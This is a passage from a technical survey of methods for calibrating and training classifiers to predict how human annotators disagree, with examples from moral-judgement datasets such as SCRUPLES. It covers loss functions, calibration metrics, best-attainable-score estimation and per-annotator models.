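Fitting a temperature to majority labels can also worsen calibration against the annotators' distribution. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial dataset of points in three clusters. Everyone agrees on the labels of the two outer clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another, so the majority label is always the same. They trained a small network and then fitted its temperature, both on majority labels. The usual calibration error, measured against majority labels, fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error against labels drawn at random from the annotators' distribution rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

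The fitted temperature was 0.62, so the procedure sharpened predictions that were already too sharp. On a contested item, the majority label leaves out the minority votes, and the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for that label approaches 1. If the loss were measured against the actual votes, it would be lowest at a probability of 0.7. Contested items therefore lower the fitted temperature when they should raise it. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that majority labels always lead to a lower temperature than vote shares do.

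Their experiments on real annotations are less dramatic than the toy case. These are the errors against the annotators' distribution for a larger version of RoBERTa on ChaosNLI:

| Calibration method | What it needs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 27.79% |
| Temperature fitted on majority labels | Majority labels | 10.55% |
| Temperature fitted on smoothed majority labels | Majority labels | 4.16% |
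| Temperature fitted on vote shares | All votes | 3.22% |
| Temperature fitted on one random vote per item | One vote per item | 2.82% |
| Dirichlet-Soft | All votes | 2.57% |

Here scaling on majority labels helped a great deal, since the original model was extremely overconfident, but it left about three times as much error as scaling on vote shares. More flexible methods did not make up for fitting on majority labels. One method, which has a separate weight for every pair of answers, had an error of 11.55% when fitted on those labels, slightly worse than a single temperature. The same method fitted on vote shares, called Dirichlet-Soft, had the lowest error in the table.

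The result for one random vote per item is the most useful in practice. Because cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, the loss on single random votes, averaged over many items, has the same minimum as the loss on full vote shares. A team can therefore calibrate a model without collecting dozens of votes per item, as long as it has kept the individual annotations and not only the majority labels.

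For teams in that position, Tao and colleagues suggest smoothing. They take the average probability that the model gives to answers other than the majority label, say 20%, and spread that much probability evenly over all the answers to make an artificial target. This assumes that the average approximates how much people disagree. Smoothing cut the error by 9% to 77% compared with ordinary temperature scaling.

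The datasets in these experiments contain photographs of everyday objects, inference problems and skin lesions, but no moral judgements. The annotators for the skin lesions were simulated. The cause of the failure is general, so the failure should also occur with moral data, but its size there is unknown.

### Telling contested items from clear ones

Even a well-calibrated model can be useless. In the earlier example, 90% of people accept the refusal in one version of the car story and 10% accept it in the other. A model that predicts 50% for both versions is calibrated but does not distinguish between them.

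Kohli separates the two qualities by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

$$B = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

The calculation first groups items with similar predictions. Reliability is the squared gap between the average prediction and the average human share in each group, and lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' human shares lie from the overall average, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the spread of human shares across all items, which no model can change. It is 0.32 for the two car stories. The model that always predicts 50% has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.32. A model that predicts 80% and 20% is slightly miscalibrated (0.02), but its resolution is 0.32, so its Brier score is 0.02.

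Some users, such as content moderators, want only a ranking of items by how contested they are. *Variance correlation* measures how well a model does this. If a share *p* of people give one of two answers, the variance of their votes is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at an even split. The measure is the correlation, across items, between this variance and the variance the model predicts. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use it alongside the average absolute distance between the predicted and actual shares, and give small examples of what each measure misses.

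Measuring the distance between the predicted and actual distributions reveals two kinds of error that the correlation between their variances can miss. If 20% of people approve of an action and the model predicts 80%, the variances are identical even though the model has the majority backwards. If 40% approve of one action and 50% of another, while the model predicts 10% and 20%, the correlation is perfect even though the model greatly understates the division on both.

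Distance, in turn, can give a better score to a model that ranks actions wrongly. Suppose the true shares for two actions are 33% and 40%, so the second is more contested. A model that predicts 40% and 33% has an average error of 7 points but ranks the wrong action as more contested. A model that predicts 15% and 40% has a larger average error, 9 points, but would send the right case to the moderator. Anyone who wants both a forecast and a ranking should report both measures, as Ni and colleagues do for hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers.

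Ranking items reliably by how much annotators disagree also requires more than a few votes per item. Kohli estimated the entropy of each ChaosNLI item from a few annotators and compared it with the entropy from all 100. The correlation was 0.44 with three annotators, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with twenty. A model's poor variance correlation on a dataset with three votes per item may therefore be due as much to the small number of votes as to the model.

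### Which scores agree with experts

A score might also be judged by whether people who look at the predictions agree with it. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) tried this with practising lawyers. Lawyers had sorted requests for help sent to an Australian legal charity into 33 areas of law, often choosing more than one area per request. The same lawyers or others then saw a request with two distributions, one from the annotators and one from a model, and said which was more accurate. They could also answer "both" or "neither".

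Kurniawan and colleagues then compared each model's scores with how often the lawyers picked its distribution. The correlation was 0.69 for Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of Kullback–Leibler divergence, reversed so that higher is better) and 0.61 for a new measure of overlap called soft micro F1. It was 0.44 for ordinary micro F1, which uses only majority labels, and −0.20 for entropy correlation, which is similar to variance correlation. Only the first two results were statistically significant, and none was significant when calculated from ranks instead of values.

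They recommend reporting both leading scores, or just the overlap measure if there is room for only one, because it is easier to explain. When each person gives exactly one answer, the overlap measure equals one minus the total variation distance. For the car it is 0.70, so the model got 70% of the distribution right. The reversed Jensen–Shannon score for the same prediction is 0.91, which makes the 30-point error look much smaller than it is.

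Kurniawan and colleagues' experiment doesn't really support their conclusion that entropy correlation is a poor metric. The lawyers judged one request at a time, and nobody can tell from a single request whether a model ranks hundreds of them correctly. The lawyers' agreement with each other was also low (0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The experiment used one private dataset about law, so how the scores rank for moral judgements remains open.

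### The best attainable score

A cross-entropy of 1.03 is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest achievable score, which depends on how the population divides. Treating the observed vote shares as the population's true shares underestimates this floor. If a population divides 80 to 20, the floor is 0.50. But three voters will often be unanimous, which gives an estimate of zero, and the average estimate is only 0.31. A perfect model, which scores 0.50 on average, would therefore wrongly appear to have a lot of room for improvement.

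A person asked for a verdict gives one answer rather than a distribution, so human performance is not a good target either. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimate the score of an imaginary oracle that knows every story's judgement distribution but not which people will vote. They call their estimator BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus).

It starts from the assumption that voters are independent draws from the population. If story *i* has the true shares *p_i* and receives *N_i* votes, the vote counts *Y_i* follow a multinomial distribution, the many-answer version of repeated coin flips:

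$$Y_i \sim \mathrm{Multinomial}(p_i, N_i)$$

Since the true shares are unknown, a *Dirichlet distribution* can describe which shares are plausible. It is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1, with one positive number α for each answer. The average share of an answer is its α divided by the sum of all the α values, and a larger sum means less variation around that average. With two answers, α values of (6, 4) and (60, 40) both give an average share of 60% for the first answer, but the standard deviation falls from 15 percentage points to 5. Values below 1 make lopsided splits more common than even ones.

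Lourie and colleagues choose the α values that make the votes in the whole dataset most probable. This amounts to learning how contested its stories tend to be. They then update the result for each story, which only requires adding its vote counts:

$$p_i \mid Y_i \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha + Y_i)$$

Finally, they average the oracle's score over all the shares that this distribution allows. For cross-entropy the average has an exact form:

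$$s_i = -\sum_j \frac{Y_{ij}}{N_i}\Big[\psi(\alpha_j + Y_{ij}) - \psi\big(\textstyle\sum_k \alpha_k + N_i\big)\Big]$$

where *j* runs over the answers and ψ is the digamma function, a standard function that is close to the logarithm for large numbers. The average of *s_i* over all stories is the estimate.

For the car story, setting α = (1, 1) treats every split as equally plausible beforehand. Adding the six-to-four vote gives (7, 5), for which the formula gives 0.717, compared with 0.673 from the shortcut. The formula's estimate is higher because the population probably doesn't divide exactly as these ten voters did.

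Lourie and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets for which they knew the oracle's true score. The table gives the relative error of the estimate. Macro F1 is an accuracy measure that counts rare and common answers equally.

| Simulation | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes distributed as in the Anecdotes | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Three annotators per item | 1.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
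| True shares from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The estimator is accurate even with three annotators, and even when the true shares don't follow a single Dirichlet distribution. But all three simulations draw the votes independently. If forum users tend to follow earlier verdicts, their votes agree more than their private opinions do, and the estimated floor for those opinions is too low.

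On the Anecdotes, the best model Lourie and colleagues trained in 2021 scored 1.030, and the estimated floor is 0.742. A forecast that ignores the story and always gives the overall frequencies of the five verdicts is a fairer baseline than five equal shares. With the frequencies in the tuning data, it would score roughly 1.13. This is approximate because the frequencies count each vote equally, while the model's score counts each story equally. The model covered only about a quarter of the distance from this baseline to the floor, though its progress looks better when measured from the 1.609 that equal shares score. On the Dilemmas, an even split scores 0.693, the best model scored 0.566, and the floor is 0.498.

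Lourie and colleagues separate disagreement from model uncertainty with an altered last layer based on the Dirichlet distribution. The layer takes the exponential of each raw score, as the softmax does, but uses the results as α values instead of dividing them by their sum. Scores of 2.0 and 1.6 become 7.39 and 4.95, which means "about 60%, give or take 13 points". Scores of 12.0 and 11.6 become roughly 163,000 and 109,000, which also average 60% but with almost no uncertainty. Training this layer requires the number of votes for each answer, because six votes out of ten are weaker evidence of a 60% share than 600 out of a thousand.

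## Training on vote shares instead of majority labels

To train a model, an algorithm computes a score called the *loss* on the training items, changes the model's weights slightly to reduce that score, and repeats this many thousands of times. For the car story, with six votes for "acceptable" and four for "unacceptable", at least four losses are reasonable, and they do not all lead to the same prediction.

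### Four losses for one story

The usual choice keeps only the majority label, *y\**, and penalizes the model for giving it a low probability:

$$L_{\text{majority}} = -\ln q(y^*)$$

This loss is 0.51 if the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 60%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. It keeps falling as that probability approaches 100%, regardless of what the other four people said.

The second option is cross-entropy against the soft label, with *s*(*y*) as the vote share:

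$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_y s(y) \ln q(y)$$

It is lowest when the model predicts 60%.

The third uses the raw counts *c*(*y*), as though each vote were a separate training example:

$$L_{\text{counts}} = -\sum_y c(y) \ln q(y)$$

For the car, the counts loss is ten times the soft loss, so the best prediction is still 60%. The choice between them matters only when a model learns from many stories at once. The soft loss weights every story equally, while the counts loss gives a story with 1,000 votes 125 times the weight of a story with eight.

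The fourth is the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, which trains the altered last layer that Lourie and colleagues use, with its α values in place of probabilities. If *A* is the sum of the α values and *N* the number of votes, the probability of the observed counts is

$$P(c \mid \alpha) = \frac{N!\;\Gamma(A)}{\Gamma(N + A)} \prod_y \frac{\Gamma(c(y) + \alpha(y))}{c(y)!\;\Gamma(\alpha(y))}$$

and the loss is −ln *P*. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, with Γ(*n*) = (*n* − 1)! for whole ones. *Scaling Laws for Galaxy Images* (2024), which applies the same loss to volunteers' votes about photographs of galaxies, explains it with coin flips. The model describes which biases a coin might have, and the loss depends on how likely such a coin was to give the observed number of heads.

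The SCRUPLES paper's version of this formula has Γ(*c*(*y*)) where the standard one has *c*(*y*)!, which equals Γ(*c*(*y*) + 1). The printed version cannot be evaluated when an answer received no votes, because Γ(0) is infinite. For all other stories, the error does not affect training, because the term does not depend on the model's output.

### What the Dirichlet-multinomial loss adds

The parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict an even split on average. With (1, 1), all eleven results of a ten-person vote are equally likely, so the probability of a unanimous vote either way is 2/11, or about 18%. With (50, 50), it is about 0.3%. So (1, 1) represents complete uncertainty about how people divide, while (50, 50) represents fairly high confidence that they divide evenly.

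The loss determines which of the two a model learns to output. The table compares a story on which people split five to five with the two versions of the car story that a model cannot tell apart, where the votes are nine to one for the beach trip and one to nine for the hospital visit.

| Model's output | Loss on a 9–1 or 1–9 vote | Loss on a 5–5 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet-multinomial, (1, 1) | 2.40 | 2.40 |
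| Dirichlet-multinomial, (50, 50) | 4.38 | 1.45 |
| Soft label, 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Large parameters help only if the votes are close to even. The soft loss is the same whether the model is ignorant or people disagree, so it does not train the model to distinguish the two.

The model can't learn from a single story how large the sum *A* of its parameters should be. For the car's six-to-four vote, the loss is 1.74 with parameters (6, 4) and 1.43 with (60, 40), and it keeps falling as the parameters grow in the same proportion. The model's errors on similar-looking stories stop them from growing. Wang, Li and Wang (2026) make this point about video clips in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*. A model can have a large *A* without a high loss only where its average prediction reliably matches the votes on similar clips.

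If *A* grows without limit, the distribution becomes an ordinary multinomial, as *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (2021) notes. The negative logarithm of a multinomial is the counts loss plus a constant, so training on counts is equivalent to using the Dirichlet-multinomial loss with a model that allows no uncertainty about the split.

A few votes per item give only weak information about *A*. When Wang and colleagues simulated clips with known values of *A*, the rank correlation between the fitted and true values was 0.20 with five votes per clip and 0.41 with twenty. The median story in the Anecdotes has eight votes, so such a layer's confidence about a single story may be unreliable.

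### The comparison on SCRUPLES

In 2021 Lourie and colleagues tested all four losses on RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT. They fine-tuned both models, which means that they continued the training of an existing language model on the new task. These are the cross-entropies on the development set, where lower is better:

| Training loss | BERT, Anecdotes | RoBERTa, Anecdotes | BERT, Dilemmas | RoBERTa, Dilemmas |
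|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.081 | 1.043 | 0.604 | 0.578 |
| Soft label | 1.053 | 1.027 | 0.594 | 0.570 |
| Counts | 1.074 | 1.045 | 0.598 | 0.570 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.059 | 1.027 | 0.595 | 0.570 |
| Best attainable (BEST estimate) | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

Soft labels beat majority labels in every column. In the Dilemmas, every pair has the same number of training votes, so the soft and counts losses are equivalent, yet BERT's scores with the two losses differ by 0.004. Differences of that size between other losses are therefore probably noise. In these results, the Dirichlet-multinomial loss is no better than soft labels at predicting vote shares, so the reason to use it is that it provides a separate measure of confidence.

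The counts loss did badly on the Anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the cause is uneven weighting, because some stories have thousands more votes than others and so count for more in the loss. A few hundred votes are enough to estimate a story's share to within a few percentage points. Further votes give the model almost no information about other stories, but they continue to increase that story's influence on training, even though the evaluation weights every story equally.

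Lourie and colleagues point out that the Dirichlet-multinomial loss also gives more weight to stories with many votes, and that evening out the weights might improve its score. But the weight levels off as votes increase. If the parameters sum to 10, *N* votes count for about as much as 11*N*/(*N* + 10) independent votes, which is 4.9 for a typical story with eight votes and 10.9 for a popular one with 1,000. The popular story then has about twice the weight of the typical one, compared with 125 times under the counts loss. This may be why the Dirichlet-multinomial loss did about as well as soft labels while the counts loss did not.

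Majority labels did little damage because a model trained on them often cannot predict the majority's verdict on a new story, and this uncertainty flattens its predictions much as real disagreement would. Lourie and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to every model, which removes much of any remaining overconfidence, and majority labels would probably look worse without it.

On the Anecdotes, changing the loss reduced RoBERTa's distance from the best attainable score by only about 5%, from 0.308 to 0.292. That left the model roughly a quarter of the way from a constant forecast to the best attainable score. On the Dilemmas, the remaining distance was 0.075, and the model had covered about 62% of the way from an even split to the best attainable score.

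Lourie and colleagues think much of the difficulty comes from following a complicated narrative rather than making basic ethical judgements. Results from their simplest models support this. A classifier given only which words and short phrases occurred scored 0.657 on the Dilemmas, clearly better than the 0.693 from an even split, but on the Anecdotes it did no better than giving all five verdicts equal shares. Single words carry information in the Dilemmas. For example, actions beginning with "ruining" were the worse of the pair in 92 of 110 cases, and those beginning with "ordering" in only three of 34. The Anecdotes average around 400 words and involve people doing several things for several reasons, so the same word can describe an offence in one story and an excuse in another.

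This reading is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in other ways, including the number of possible answers and who gave them. Some of the gap may also be impossible to close using the text alone, since early comments may have swayed later voters.

### Later tests

Larger models did not automatically do better. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters on SCRUPLES. Cross-entropy on the Dilemmas fell from 0.732 to 0.699 for Zephyr, from 0.709 to 0.700 for Mistral and from 0.743 to 0.684 for Llama. The paper describes these improvements as significant, but always answering "50%" scores 0.693, which is better than the tuned Zephyr and Mistral and only slightly worse than the tuned Llama. The much smaller RoBERTa had reached 0.566 three years earlier.

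For the Anecdotes, Senthilkumar and colleagues reduced the five verdicts to "right" and "wrong", so their scores are not comparable with those in the table above. The tuned models scored between 0.601 and 0.665. If "wrong" covers votes against the author and votes against everybody, always predicting the overall vote shares would score roughly 0.65, and only Llama's 0.601 is clearly better. The study is good evidence that these models were badly calibrated before tuning, but it doesn't show that models of this size cannot learn the shares, since a better training setup might have worked.

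More recent comparisons of soft and majority labels use other subjective tasks. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, kept a pretrained model fixed and trained only a small network on top of it, ten times for each type of label. The numbers are Kullback–Leibler divergences from the annotators' vote shares:

| Task | Annotators per item | Majority labels | Soft labels | Reduction |
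|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous photographs | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |
| Inference (ChaosNLI) | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |

The average reduction across the three tasks is 20%. The paper gives it as 32%, but that is the figure for photographs alone. Politeness is the closest of the three tasks to moral judgement, and its result suggests that soft labels can help even with about seven votes per item. Accuracy against the majority label rose by 3.5 percentage points on ChaosNLI and hardly changed on the other two tasks. The correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy on ChaosNLI rose from 0.13 to 0.28, but the model was still poor at telling contested items from clear ones.

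Training on soft labels sometimes slightly lowers accuracy. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), BERT fitted the vote shares substantially better after training on soft labels that accounted for the emotions' intensity, but its macro F1 dropped from 0.616 to 0.607. People who need only a single label can also use the vote shares as a side task. In *Beyond Black & White* (2021), Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues trained networks to predict both the usual label and the soft label. With cross-entropy loss on the side task, accuracy at tagging parts of speech rose from 85.7% to 86.8%. The gain persisted when the main labels were majority votes, so it did not come only from extra information in the soft labels.

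Wang and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison of soft labels with the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, using video clips in which ten people had labelled the facial expressions. The two losses gave almost the same divergence from the vote shares (0.41 for soft labels, 0.42 for Dirichlet-multinomial), as they had on SCRUPLES. The Dirichlet-multinomial loss gave a lower calibration error (0.036, compared with 0.052 for soft labels), but this is the usual measure of calibration against majority labels, and that measure can be misleading when people disagree.

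### Training on one vote at a time

With five votes per item, a soft label is a rough estimate, and a model that fits it closely also learns its sampling errors. One remedy is to train on a single vote per item in each pass through the data and a different vote in the next pass. Over ten passes, the target for the car would be "acceptable" six times and "unacceptable" four times. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove that randomly drawn votes give the same loss as soft labels on average. The gradient of the soft loss with respect to each raw score is *q* − *s*, the prediction minus the vote share, and the gradient from single votes varies around this value.

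In their experiments the variation seemed to help. They trained image classifiers on photographs, with votes drawn at random from a larger pool, and measured cross-entropy against the full pool's vote shares:

| Votes per photograph | Soft labels | One random vote per pass | Cycling through the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
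| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Training on single votes gave better results in every comparison, but each comparison rests on five training runs and none is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the full set of votes was available, the methods tied at about 0.51, while majority labels scored 0.73. The sampled vote had to keep changing, because cross-entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when each one was kept for 50 passes.

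Nobody seems to have tried this on the Anecdotes. It would have a further advantage there because each story contributes one vote per pass, no matter how many votes it has. The method therefore uses individual votes without the uneven weighting that hurt the counts loss.

### Pooling similar items

Another way to deal with sparse votes is to pool them across similar items. If twenty stories with three votes each have the same underlying even split, combining their votes cuts the standard error from 0.29 to 0.06. Stories with the same underlying split are hard to find, though.

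*Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues, 2023) proposes CrowdOpinion, a method that represents each item by its text, converted to a list of numbers *x*, and its vote shares *y*. A weight *w* between 0 and 1 sets how much the text matters, so the combined description is (*wx*, (1 − *w*)*y*). A clustering algorithm groups items with similar descriptions, and every item in a group receives the group's average vote shares as its new soft label. In one variant, each item's group consists of all items within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of it. An ordinary classifier then learns to predict the averaged shares from the text.

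They tested it on posts from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, with questions such as which emotion a comment expresses or whether its writer meant to offend. None of the datasets contains verdicts on moral dilemmas. Pooling reduced the divergence from the actual vote shares on all six tasks, but the size of the reduction varied widely. On one question about job-related tweets, with ten annotators per tweet, the divergence fell from 1.09 to 0.43. On the emotions dataset, with 28 possible answers and about four annotators per comment, it fell only from 2.01 to 1.99. Clustering on both text and vote shares did better than clustering on vote shares alone in only two of the six tasks, and the improvement was slight.

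The Facebook posts had 862 reactions each on average, so their shares were already precise, but pooling still cut the divergence from 0.86 to 0.68. Sparse votes therefore can't be the whole reason pooling helped. With 1,000 training posts per task, part of the benefit presumably came from smoother targets, which the classifier was less able to memorise.

Grouping items by votes alone is also limited when each item has very few votes. If all three annotators of a contested item happen to agree, the method groups it with other unanimous items, and averaging leaves its share at 100%. One could tell only from the text that the item resembles others on which people split.

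But including the text can also make predictions worse. One Facebook post reported on the search for a child taken into the water, and 795 people reacted with "sad". Grouping by votes preserved this near-consensus, predicting a 91% share for "sad". When Weerasooriya and colleagues included the text, the predicted share fell to 17% and then to 13%, presumably because the post's wording resembled that of posts with other reactions. An average score over the whole dataset would hide such a failure.

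Weerasooriya and colleagues see some of the model's departures from the votes as an advantage. The only annotator of a joke about the Ku Klux Klan thought that the writer probably had not meant to offend. The model gave weight to the possibility that the offence was intended, and Weerasooriya and colleagues consider this right. Neither one vote nor their agreement with the model can settle what a population thinks, which only more votes could do.

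Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) also applied pooling to moral judgements in *Morality is Contextual*. They wrote 300 scenarios about six kinds of action, such as euthanasia, stealing and lying to support someone, and asked 101 people to choose between blame, neutral and support. Their system, COMETH, compares scenarios about the same action and adds a scenario to an existing group if its vote shares are close enough to the group's. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. The answers were 18% blame, 24% neutral and 59% support, and COMETH added the scenario to a group with shares of 8%, 33% and 59%.

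To predict judgements of a new scenario, COMETH uses a language model to check for features such as an armed attacker, then uses learned weights on these features to find the most likely group. Researchers can therefore see which circumstances affect the prediction. COMETH's most likely answer matched the majority about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models asked directly. That baseline is weak, since random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time. Morlat and colleagues also scored only the majority label, even though the groups contain full vote shares, so the experiment doesn't show whether pooling improves predictions of how people divide on moral questions.

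## Modelling individual annotators and combining them

When only three people judge an item, its vote share depends heavily on who they were. If they were the three strictest annotators on a team, a mild offence will look serious. Pooling votes from similar items reduces this problem. A model can instead learn how each annotator tends to answer, predict what the rest of the team would have said about the item, and add up the predictions.

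For a team of 23 annotators, this gives 23 votes instead of three. If the predictions were perfect and the team were a random sample of the population, the standard error for an even split would fall from 0.29 to 0.10. A better model could not reduce it further, because the combined predictions describe only the team, and 23 people are still a small sample.

### Adding up three predictions

Suppose a model has learned from three annotators, Ana, Ben and Carla, and predicts how each would judge the man who won't lend his car. The predicted share is a weighted sum:

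$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_a w_a\, q(y \mid x, a)$$

Here *q*(*y* | *x*, *a*) is the predicted probability that annotator *a* gives answer *y* to item *x*, and the weights *w* add up to 1.

| Annotator | Age | Predicted probability of "acceptable" | Equal weights | Population weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Under 40 | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Ben | Under 40 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Carla | 40 or over | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
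| Weighted sum | | | 0.57 | 0.42 |

With equal weights, the model predicts that 57% of people would accept the refusal. But if 60% of the population is 40 or over, Carla has to count for 60% of the total, and the prediction falls to 42%, which reverses the majority. This correction relies on the assumption that Carla is typical of people her age. A model trained on vote shares alone can't be corrected this way, because vote shares already combine her vote with the others. Modelling annotators separately also lets a user choose who is on the panel, as in a method called jury learning.

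Averaging annotators' predicted probabilities is usually better than counting their most likely answers. If the model gives each of three annotators a 60% chance of accepting the refusal, the average is 60%, but counting the most likely answers gives 100% acceptance.

### One output per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, compared three designs on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts as hate speech or not, with about three annotators per post. The first design trains a separate BERT model for each annotator. The second trains one model whose final layer has 18 yes-or-no outputs. The third also shares most of the network, but gives each annotator a separate final layer, called a *head*. A post with three labels directly trains only three heads, but it also improves the shared part of the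 network, which all 18 heads use.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged posts that were hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flagged). For the majority label, each of the three annotator designs uses the majority vote of its 18 predictions.

| Design | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
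| Trained on majority labels | 57.32 | | 20.5 minutes |
| Separate model per annotator | 53.54 | 60.94 | 158.4 minutes |
| One layer with 18 outputs | 56.94 | 60.65 | 22.8 minutes |
| One head per annotator | 59.49 | 63.20 | 22.3 minutes |

Separate models took seven times as long to train and did worst on the majority label, presumably because each one learned only from the posts its own annotator had labelled. The heads did best, even at predicting the majority label, which the ordinary model was trained on. The heads and the ordinary model predicted different labels for 1,945 posts, and the heads matched the annotators' majority on about two thirds of these.

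The heads were less successful on a dataset of Reddit comments, which 82 annotators had labelled with emotions such as fear and joy. They beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. Twenty-nine of the annotators had labelled fewer than 1,000 comments, and some had never used a particular emotion label, so their heads had no positive examples of that emotion to learn from. Without those 29 people, the heads beat the ordinary model on four emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. Data this sparse would be normal on a forum, where many users presumably vote only a few times.

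One remedy is to group annotators who tend to agree and train one model per group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this did better on subjective tasks than using majority labels or training one model per annotator, and used fewer resources than training one model per annotator.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also used the heads to find contested posts. The variance of the heads' predictions correlated more strongly with the annotators' disagreement than the ordinary model's confidence did. However, a single network trained to predict the disagreement directly did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47, so someone who only wants to flag contested items may not need to model individual annotators.

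The heads can also get the share badly wrong. None of the annotators who saw the post "I am beginning to think being straight is misconduct" labelled it hate speech, but ten of the 18 heads predicted that label. The example comes from a list of posts that the two models classified differently, so it is not typical.

### Annotator layers for moral language

Ren and colleagues applied the approach to the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, whose annotators marked which moral concerns a tweet expresses. For each pair of concerns, such as care and harm, a classifier chooses between three labels: the virtue, the vice, or neither ("absent"). BERT turns tweet *i* into a list of 768 numbers, *h_i*. An ordinary classifier computes three raw scores from this list, which are the same for every annotator:

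$$l_i = W h_i + b$$

The first variant adds a fixed adjustment for annotator *j*:

$$l'_{ij} = l_i + B_j$$

*B_j* contains one number per label, so 23 annotators need only 69 extra parameters. During training, a penalty keeps the average adjustment close to zero, so that *l_i* describes a typical annotator. In the car example, raw scores of 2.0 for "acceptable" and 1.6 for "unacceptable" gave a 60% chance of acceptance. An annotator with adjustments of +0.5 and −0.5 would have an 80% chance of accepting the refusal, and an annotator with the opposite adjustments would have a 35% chance.

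The adjustment is the same for every item, so the lenient annotator is more lenient about everything. With two possible answers, this variant also ranks the items in the same order for every annotator, so it cannot represent both someone who minds lying more than stealing and someone who minds stealing more.

The second variant can do so. It first reduces the tweet to 256 features, *z_i*, and then gives each annotator a full set of weights on them:

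$$l'_{ij} = W_j z_i + b_j$$

This takes 771 numbers per annotator and is close to the design with one head per person. For example, one annotator's scores can now depend strongly on words about family, and another's on words about the police.

To test the models, Ren and colleagues divided the tweets into five parts and used each part once as the test set. They kept all the labels for a tweet in the same part, so a model could not learn from other people's labels for a test tweet. The table gives macro F1 on individual annotators' labels.

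| Moral concern | Ordinary BERT | Fixed adjustment | Full set of weights | Gain from full set over BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Overall | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

The paper gives an average of 66.8 for the fixed adjustment, but the five scores average 66.6. The improvement was largest for authority and purity, two of the concerns on which annotators agreed least. This makes sense, because giving a model the annotator's identity can help only where annotators differ.

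It is less clear how much of this is moral outlook. Ren and colleagues replaced the learned adjustments with a count of how often each annotator used a label compared with the whole team, and the results were about as good. So the fixed adjustment seems to help mostly by capturing that some people use moral labels more freely than others. The learned adjustments differ in size from the counts, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that they contain something more. Any extra information didn't noticeably improve the predictions, however.

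Two annotators who labelled similar tweets provide better evidence of a difference in outlook. Both leaned towards "harm" and away from "care", but on fairness one leaned towards "absent" and the other away from it. A general habit of applying labels freely would not produce that pattern.

### Better on individuals, worse in sum

These F1 scores don't show that the annotator layers predict the distribution better. Ordinary BERT has to give the same answer for everyone who read a tweet, so if three annotators split two to one, it can match at most two of them, even if it predicts the two-thirds share exactly. A model that is given each annotator's identity can match all three. Ren and colleagues did not compare predicted vote shares with actual ones.

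They tested one way of combining the individual predictions. For each tweet, they averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators, took the label with the highest average, and compared it with the aggregated label. The fixed adjustment did about as well as ordinary BERT trained on aggregated labels. The full set of weights did substantially worse, although it was by far the best at predicting individual annotators' labels.

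Ren and colleagues attribute this to how the corpus is divided into groups of annotators who labelled different tweets. A sum over all 23 people includes predictions about how someone would label tweets unlike any they had seen. Such a prediction can be far off when it relies on 771 numbers fitted to other tweets, while a fixed adjustment is too simple to add much error.

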